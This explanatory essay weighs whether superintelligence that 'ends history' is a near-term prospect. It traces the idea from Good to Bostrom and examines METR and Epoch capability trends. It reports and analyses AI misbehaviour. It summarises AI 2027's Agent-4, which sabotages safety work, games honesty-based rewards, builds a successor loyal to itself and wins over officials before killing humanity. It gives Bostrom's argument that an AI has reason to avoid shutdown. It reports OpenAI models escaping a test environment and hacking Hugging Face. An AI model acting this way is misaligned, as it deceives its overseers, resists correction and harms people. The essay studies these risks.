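# Is History-Ending Superintelligence a Serious Near-Term Prospect or a Speculative Narrative?

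## What is claimed, and where did the claim come from?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform the best humans in nearly every field of mental work. Several heads of AI companies, and some outside researchers and forecasters, expect such a system within a few years. They think it could change human life more than any earlier invention, or end human history. Many other researchers, economists and executives call these predictions speculation, and some suspect a commercial motive.

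The companies at the centre of the argument are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the heads of all three had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI is an AI system that can do most mental work about as well as a skilled person, so it would be less capable than superintelligence. Definitions of both terms vary, which explains some of the disagreement.

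### How developers train and run a model

A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output. An automatic procedure sets the weights. The developer has the network predict roughly an internet's worth of text, one fragment at a time, and after each batch of predictions the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuations more likely. Predicting that much text well takes a great deal of knowledge, which the network ends up storing. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions. After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model long runs of tasks, such as programming problems, and strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

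Training of this kind shapes a model's behaviour without installing rules. A company can write a document saying how its model should behave and train the model to follow it, but *AI 2027* points out that the company can't look inside the finished network to check whether the training worked. Much of the worry about controlling AI starts from this limitation.

A company runs a model by loading its weights onto chips, and it can run many thousands of copies from one set of weights at the same time. An agent is a model that uses software tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and conduct research experiments. *AI 2027* puts the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) at 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and for GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much.

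Developers and outsiders compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers, or faulty programs with tests that a correct repair will pass. A high score shows that the model can do those tasks, but people often dispute how much it shows about anything else.

Recursive self-improvement is easy to confuse with an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Even a modest speedup counts, such as when AI help lets a laboratory make a week and a half's progress in one week and the resulting model helps slightly more. An intelligence explosion is the strong version, in which progress keeps speeding up until years of progress take months or less.

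### Four ways to end history

"Ending history" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The mildest meaning of "history-ending" is a change at least as large as the industrial revolution. AI with that effect is called transformative AI. History in the ordinary sense continues, though work and wealth might become unrecognisable. A second meaning is the permanent loss of human control, where people are alive, perhaps comfortable, but their decisions no longer affect the course of events. A third is permanent rule by a few people, whose AI systems obey them so reliably that they no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. The last is human extinction.

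Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI on his blog *thezvi*, keeps separate timelines for several of these, including when human decisions will stop mattering, when AI systems will be visibly in charge, and when everybody will be dead. Other writers distinguish them less carefully. When the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote in 2026 that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for something much more gradual.

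### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

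That proviso has since grown into a research field, but Good was hopeful. He opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. His argument establishes that a better designer can make a better design, but it leaves out how much harder each improvement might be than the one before.

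Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its popular name, the "singularity". He says in *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) that he had been putting the idea forward since a magazine piece of January 1983, but his best-known version is an essay for a NASA symposium, *Technological Singularity* (1993). The word came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have meant only that ordinary technical progress was accelerating towards something unfamiliar. For Vinge, the essential element was greater-than-human intelligence, after which old models of the world stop working. The abstract of the original, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), predicts that the means to create such intelligence will arrive within thirty years and that, shortly after, "the human era will be ended."

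Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superintelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a colleague had teased that enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising AI in thirty years. He thought nobody could prevent it, since each advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban only lets someone else get there first. He also did not believe that people could confine a mind that thinks a million times faster than they do. He listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes. If superintelligence was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to push it further.

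By the 2010s a small organization in Berkeley, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was working on the idea. Two of its staff, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), defined the intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading from human-level AI, "fairly rapidly", to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Good had required only that a machine surpass any individual person. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then organized the scattered arguments into a systematic case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. He added that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

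### The two texts of 2025

Two works published in 2025 brought these ideas to a wide audience. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill all humans. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with four others after about 25 tabletop exercises. It is a month-by-month story with accompanying forecasts.

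The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on models that help with AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of a model called Agent-2, and the American and Chinese governments settle into an arms race. Agent-3 follows in March. It writes code better than the best human engineers, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress is still only about four times faster than with humans alone because coding was only one of the bottlenecks. By September there are 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking at about 50 times human speed, and together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week.

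Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its training rewarded success at tasks and did not always distinguish honest reports from those that merely looked honest. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, but the signs are circumstantial and the Chinese competitor is two months behind. Someone leaks a memo to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

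*AI 2027* splits here into alternative endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor wins over officials by being extremely useful to them. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still have changed course, but nobody notices. Two years of prosperity follow, with cures for most diseases. Then, in mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons to make room for its factories. The story therefore puts two and a half years between the loss of control and extinction.

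In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to models that reason in readable English. By April 2028 it has a superintelligence that, as far as anyone can tell, does what it should. Humanity survives, but ten to twenty executives and officials now sit at the top of the chain of command, and some of them have already daydreamed about taking over the world.

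*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also say the scenario becomes much less certain after 2026. Up to then it mostly extends existing trends. From 2027 on, everything depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and they thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the one described.

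### The "singularity" in the present tense

In 2026 some heads of AI companies stopped talking about the singularity as a future event. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity stood in its "foothills" and that AI could have 100 times the impact of the industrial revolution, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. Elon Musk wrote on X that the singularity had arrived, as The Week reported in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. A few weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in a podcast episode of 25 July, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He expected it to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.

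In The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity*, Altman describes an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He had already written in a June 2025 essay that humanity was "past the event horizon". The singularity he describes is closer to von Neumann's than to Vinge's. It is a period of fast progress that people are living through, and someone could accept his account without believing that any machine yet surpasses human intelligence.

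The scientist Gary Marcus made roughly this complaint. He wrote that none of the executives had defined the term, and that on any reading "we just are not actually there yet". He said people could still switch the systems off, and he expected no singularity this decade. Bostrom took a position in between. According to The Week, he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in systems that still cannot learn continually, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

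Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most of these companies use. He dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". In September he gave AI doomsday "a 0% chance" and suggested that people who warn of it have ulterior reasons, as Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). Yet the same month he said that superintelligence is already here, if defined task by task. His examples, in Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, were driving and protein analysis. That definition is weak enough to include a pocket calculator, which outperforms people at arithmetic. Huang and Altman can therefore both say that we have passed a famous threshold while disagreeing about nearly everything that people care about in it.

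### Five claims in one

The claim that a few companies may soon end history is easier to assess without the word "singularity". Five things would have to be true for the claim to hold, and evidence can count for or against each separately.

1. **Ability.** AI will exceed people at nearly all mental work.
2. **Self-acceleration.** AI will speed up its own development.
3. **Impact.** Superior ability will quickly change the world outside the laboratory.
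4. **Escape.** The change could slip out of human control.
5. **Concentration.** A few developers could bring it about.

Few outcomes need all five, as a comparison with the four meanings of "ending history" brings out.

| Outcome | Ability | Self-acceleration | Impact | Escape | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Much of it | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
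| Permanent loss of human control | Needed in strategic fields | Not needed, but cuts the warning time | AI must hold real power | Needed | Not needed |
| Permanent rule by a few people | Needed in strategic fields | Not needed, but helps one group pull ahead | Needed | Must fail: the AI has to obey its owners | Needed |
| Extinction at the hands of an AI system | Needed in strategic fields | Not needed, but cuts the warning time | AI must gain the physical means | Needed | Not needed |

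Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog *Noahpinion*, argues that an intelligence explosion may matter less than people in San Francisco suppose. In about three years AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion. A few more years at that steady pace would make AI superhuman in most domains anyway. Smith adds that firms tend to adopt a technology once it passes some threshold of usefulness, after which productivity jumps where it is used, as happened with electrification. Smooth progress in the laboratory could then produce abrupt changes outside it, even without self-acceleration. Self-acceleration mainly affects the timing of the events in *AI 2027*. Without it they might still happen, but hardly in one year.

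The darker outcomes also don't require a system that excels at "nearly all mental work". One that excelled at AI research, hacking and persuasion might take control while remaining mediocre at much else. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* argues that whether AI tells better jokes than people is irrelevant to the core danger.

The row on permanent rule by a few people differs from the others because that outcome requires AI that stays obedient. Loss of control requires AI that doesn't, so the two can't describe the same system at the same time. One could still lead to the other, for example if a small group seized power with an AI that later escaped their control. Obedient AI also wouldn't make a dictatorship inevitable. *AI 2027* argues that developers who could train an AI to be loyal to particular people could very likely also train it to follow the law.

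The table omits one route to extinction because it depends on human malice. In *AI 2027*, a model well short of superintelligence can guide an amateur through making a bioweapon, and the fictional government fears that terrorists who obtained its weights might destroy civilisation. This route requires neither self-acceleration nor an AI with its own aims. For an AI to cause extinction itself, it would need a reason to kill people as well as a way to escape. In the "race" ending, it kills them because it wants the land for factories, but a reader could accept everything in the story up to that point and still doubt that motive.

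### Who accepts what

One camp accepts all five parts and is frightened. It includes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. By late 2026, all of the group's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. *AI 2027* defines this as a system that can do all the mental work of AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and calls a loss of control within the year realistic but unlikely. MIRI's writers are more certain about the ending than about the date. Their essay treats the "race" branch of *AI 2027* as the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. People in this camp generally want a pause or a slowdown. A July 2026 report, previewed by Axios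 in *First look* (2026), recommends that the United States and China undertake a "verified slowdown" to spread the transition over perhaps a decade.

Altman largely shares this view of speed and welcomes it. He concedes that the safety problems are real, but he stresses the danger of concentrated control. In the podcast interview, he contrasted "AI authoritarianism", with one model or one company as "the machine god", with putting the technology into everyone's hands. He treats the fifth part as something to fight over and gives the fourth less weight than the first camp does.

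A third group expects AI to keep improving quickly but doubts that an explosion is close. Smith summarises the technologist Ramez Naam's argument that AI can still automate only short stretches of research and that further gains will require ever more compute and money. Smith reports a similar conclusion from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These writers reject the strong form of self-acceleration, at least for now, but can accept much of the rest of the claim. In "AI as Normal Technology", the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead doubt the third part of the claim and expect institutions to absorb AI over decades.

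Others object to the first part, or to its wording. Marcus thinks AI lacks the ability. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the question of whether AI is smarter than people, because there is "no single ladder" for both to climb. They argue that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, and that its fluent speech leads people to imagine a mind catching up with theirs. On this view, the Hugging Face hack was a security failure at OpenAI.

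Huang does not fit neatly into any of these groups. He accepts that AI is superhuman at particular tasks, and he describes recursive self-improvement as a combination of familiar engineering techniques. But he denies the fourth part. According to Kiến Thức, he thinks engineers can observe, reproduce and fix faults in AI systems, with independent testing much like the audits in other industries.

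## How fast are AI capabilities growing?

Whether AI will soon exceed people at nearly all mental work depends on how capable it is now and how quickly it is improving. Both are hard to measure because the best models keep reaching near-perfect scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is then "saturated" and no longer separates a good model from a better one. Researchers write a harder benchmark, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4.

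High scores can also mislead. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Researchers have mainly tried to get around saturation by measuring the length of tasks a model can complete, or by combining many benchmarks into one score.

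### How METR builds a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do without human help. It compares very different tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete each one. The procedure has five steps.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a second or so, and the hardest take a working day or more. A program can score every one of them.
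2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. They know the field but not the particular project. Where METR has no measured time, it estimates one.
3. METR runs each model on the tasks and records how often it succeeds.
4. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

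A model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*). Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, so a model with a five-hour horizon might need only twenty minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. It will fail at about half of tasks that long.

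The choice of a 50% threshold matters more when *k* is small. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's older set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a *k* of about 0.6, a very gentle slope, and the same curve would put the 95% horizon at about two minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects for this reason that a chart built on 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. But the 80% horizon has also grown, from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

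*How to game the METR plot* makes a more technical complaint, that the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart follows almost automatically from the choice of a logistic curve. The complaint has some merit. If METR spreads its tasks evenly over a logarithmic scale and models solve a few more of them each month, the length of task they can handle will appear to grow exponentially. But the choice of curve doesn't determine the line's slope, which a forecast needs.

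### From four minutes to a working week

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table adds two later models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
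| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | at the edge of what METR could measure |

In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the width of the intervals.

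METR's estimate of how fast the time horizon doubles depends on the starting year. The doubling time is about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks used, since the older task set gave 109 days for the period since 2024. The new tasks lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the upper end of the scale relies largely on estimates.

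A test can only locate a model's limit if it includes enough tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left little to fix an upper bound. Its interval therefore extends to 66 hours, and Lee thinks the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. When Mythos Preview scored roughly 16 hours, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reported excited talk of take-off on X and METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

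METR has since added longer tasks and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that is right, the fast trend since 2024 was not an artefact and has continued through most of 2026.

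### A broader index

METR's tasks cover a narrow range of work, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, draws on many benchmarks. No two AI models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, choosing the values that best fit the available scores. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 150.

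Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch more recently estimated the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year.

Ramez Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. If ECI rises 14 points a year, the time horizon would double roughly every four months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The agreement is reassuring, but both measures depend on many of the same skills, especially programming.

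Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each one predicted the later data, mainly over the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date, a literal singularity.

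Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which developers train to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning models appeared in 2024 with a one-off jump in capabilities, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't been training models for these conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change with confidence.

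Two straight lines describe progress that sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, whereas an intelligence explosion would require progress to keep speeding up. Several curves that keep bending upwards fitted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The data up to April 2026 show that the pace of progress changed in 2024, but not whether it will change again.

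### Models the public has not seen

Public charts leave out models that companies have built but not released. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR had access to Anthropic's data for eleven weeks and saw scores for three internal models that were better than any public model's. Leaving out such models doesn't necessarily distort the measured rate of growth. If companies always release a model six months after building it, the public trend has the right slope but runs six months late. The public slope is too shallow only if the internal models' lead is growing.

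There are some signs that AI progress is speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit steady progress with one jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule this out. With them included, Anthropic's own index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. The difference looks smaller at OpenAI, whose internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compared with 14 on Epoch's public version over a somewhat longer period.

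OpenAI has also released figures for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then fell steeply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and fell again with the next internal model. During the flat years, METR's horizon rose from under four minutes to about six hours. Perplexity therefore doesn't capture most of what reasoning models added, because it reflects only the first stage of training. The steep fall in 2026 suggests that this first stage, which had looked exhausted, is improving again. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term investments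 in research and computing, and only in small part to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve results from how OpenAI measured it.

### Clean tasks and messy ones

All these measures favour work that a computer can mark. METR acknowledges this, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes through METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks are scored automatically, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. They involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalise mistakes. METR also scored tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

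An unrealistic test exaggerates what a model can do today, but it could still measure the rate of progress correctly if models improve at clean and messy work at the same rate. They may not, because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and computers can score millions of programs and mathematical answers. They can't easily score the choice of a research question, because the result may take months to judge and experts may disagree about it. Developers can therefore train models directly on the kind of task that is common in benchmarks. Epoch raises the same concern about its finding that progress has accelerated, because the three measures that sped up all rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

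METR's original study found that agents did worse on its messier tasks but improved on them at roughly the same rate as on its cleaner ones. This counts against this worry, though even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that in METR's follow-up work, agents' performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. In SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, models try to repair faults in real software, and any repair that passes the tests counts as a success. Maintainers of such software rejected half of the passing repairs for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to the summary in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

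For its November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. The researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These failures appear in the same update as the week-long horizon. They indicate how good the models' judgement was at the time, but measuring how fast it is improving would require a series of such tests over several generations of models.

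The same limitation applies to GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November. It places models in simulated workplaces across eleven fields, usually with eight hours to finish. In the finance example, a model must find the relevant facts about the purchase of a snack company among about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some scores in biology and cybersecurity, so those scores partly reflect what companies allow their models to do.

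METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. In July 2026 it gave six models the open-ended problem of speeding up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made that training more than twenty times faster. METR then estimated the budget at which a person becomes better value than the AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts it between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1%, most of it on ideas that failed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are about a year older, made no real progress on this task.

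### Naam's case from inside the companies

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that forecasters no longer need to guess how benchmarks relate to real work, because OpenAI and Google have published data on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for a single period.

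Naam uses these data to estimate the agents' 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible instructions and for faulty tools. He then uses the models' ECI scores to predict their 80% horizons on METR's scale. The predicted horizons are 41 times the observed one at Google and 33 times at OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

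Part of this gap may arise because METR times generally skilled people who are new to a project, while a specialist might do the same work up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume a specialist, the 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. As Naam acknowledges, a constant gap also matters less than it seems when the trend is exponential. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is a delay of about 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

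Naam's claim about growth therefore matters more than his claim about the level. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, the horizon on real tasks is falling further behind the trend, and waiting a fixed number of months won't close the gap.

OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, a curve like METR's drawn through the two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which isn't far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are weak because each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the typical task in either group. Even so, the slow growth Naam finds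 seems to depend a good deal on requiring an 80% success rate. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but perhaps only slightly more reliable on short ones.

Any such trend is uncertain because people may delegate different tasks as models improve, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have done so. If they delegated harder tasks, the figures understate progress. The average also covers very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

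### Extending the line to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes about seven doublings (a factor of 125). Starting from the roughly 15 minutes that Naam finds at OpenAI, it takes about thirteen (a factor of 8,000). The table's first row starts from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview, and the second starts from October 2026.

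| Starting point | 89 days per doubling | 4 months per doubling | 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success on METR's tasks | 20 months (late 2027) | 28 months (mid-2028) | 45 months (end of 2029) |
| 15 minutes, at 80% success on OpenAI's own tasks | 38 months (end of 2029) | 52 months (early 2031) | 84 months (late 2033) |

If we start instead from the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra and assume a doubling every 3.6 months, the projected date is about the middle of 2028. This newest measurement therefore hardly changes the middle estimate in the top row.

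The rows use different tasks and success rates, so they predict different events. Which one matters depends on what the AI is for. A company that wants to replace researchers needs dependable results on its own messy problems, so the lower row is closer to what it needs. A hacker who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once can do a lot with a model that usually fails. Neither row describes a system that can do everything a person does in a year, since a year's work involves colleagues, changing aims and results that nobody can grade automatically.

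Every date in the table falls within ten years, even those from Naam's starting point. A later date would require growth on real tasks to be much slower than METR's trend. The rough 80% figures for OpenAI imply growth that slow. They rise from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months, which is a doubling about every 23 months, and thirteen doublings at that rate would take about 25 years. A rate drawn from so few numbers is weak evidence, but it shows how much the dates depend on the next few rounds of company data.

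The trend could also stop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who expects this should offer a model of the slowdown that includes factors such as data-centre growth and progress in algorithms. When there is no such model, the essay proposes using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. For a trend seven years old, one version of the rule gives a 22% chance (2 divided by 7 + 2) that it ends within two more years. The same formula gives 25% for the 28 months in the upper row and 38% for the 52 months in the lower row. The rule is based only on the trend's age, so it leaves out possible shortages of chips or money, methods that stop working on harder problems, and the possibility that AI begins to speed up its own development.

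## Do present methods lack something essential?

The trend in capabilities could stop if present methods have a flaw that more computing power can't fix. Several researchers think they have identified such a flaw. Most of them made their objections before 2026, when results in puzzle games and mathematics tested some of those objections.

### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). LLMs are large language models, the text-predicting networks behind ChatGPT and Claude. LeCun thinks they lack a world model, an internal simulation that lets a person or an animal foresee what an action will do. In a 2022 position paper he proposed networks that would learn from video and other sensory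 data to predict the outline of what happens next, ignoring unpredictable details.

LeCun also argues mathematically that a language model's long answers are almost always wrong. The model writes its answer one fragment at a time. If each fragment has a chance *e* of sending the answer off course for good, an answer of *n* fragments stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 fragments and about 0.004% for 1,000. The argument assumes that the model can't notice a mistake and go back.

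Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on cases that don't. If he is right, more data would make this weakness harder to see but wouldn't fix it. He considers the networks unreliable for this reason, since a user who can't tell which cases are unfamiliar to a model can't tell when to trust it. He wants to combine networks with symbolic methods, the explicit rules and logic that ordinary software uses.

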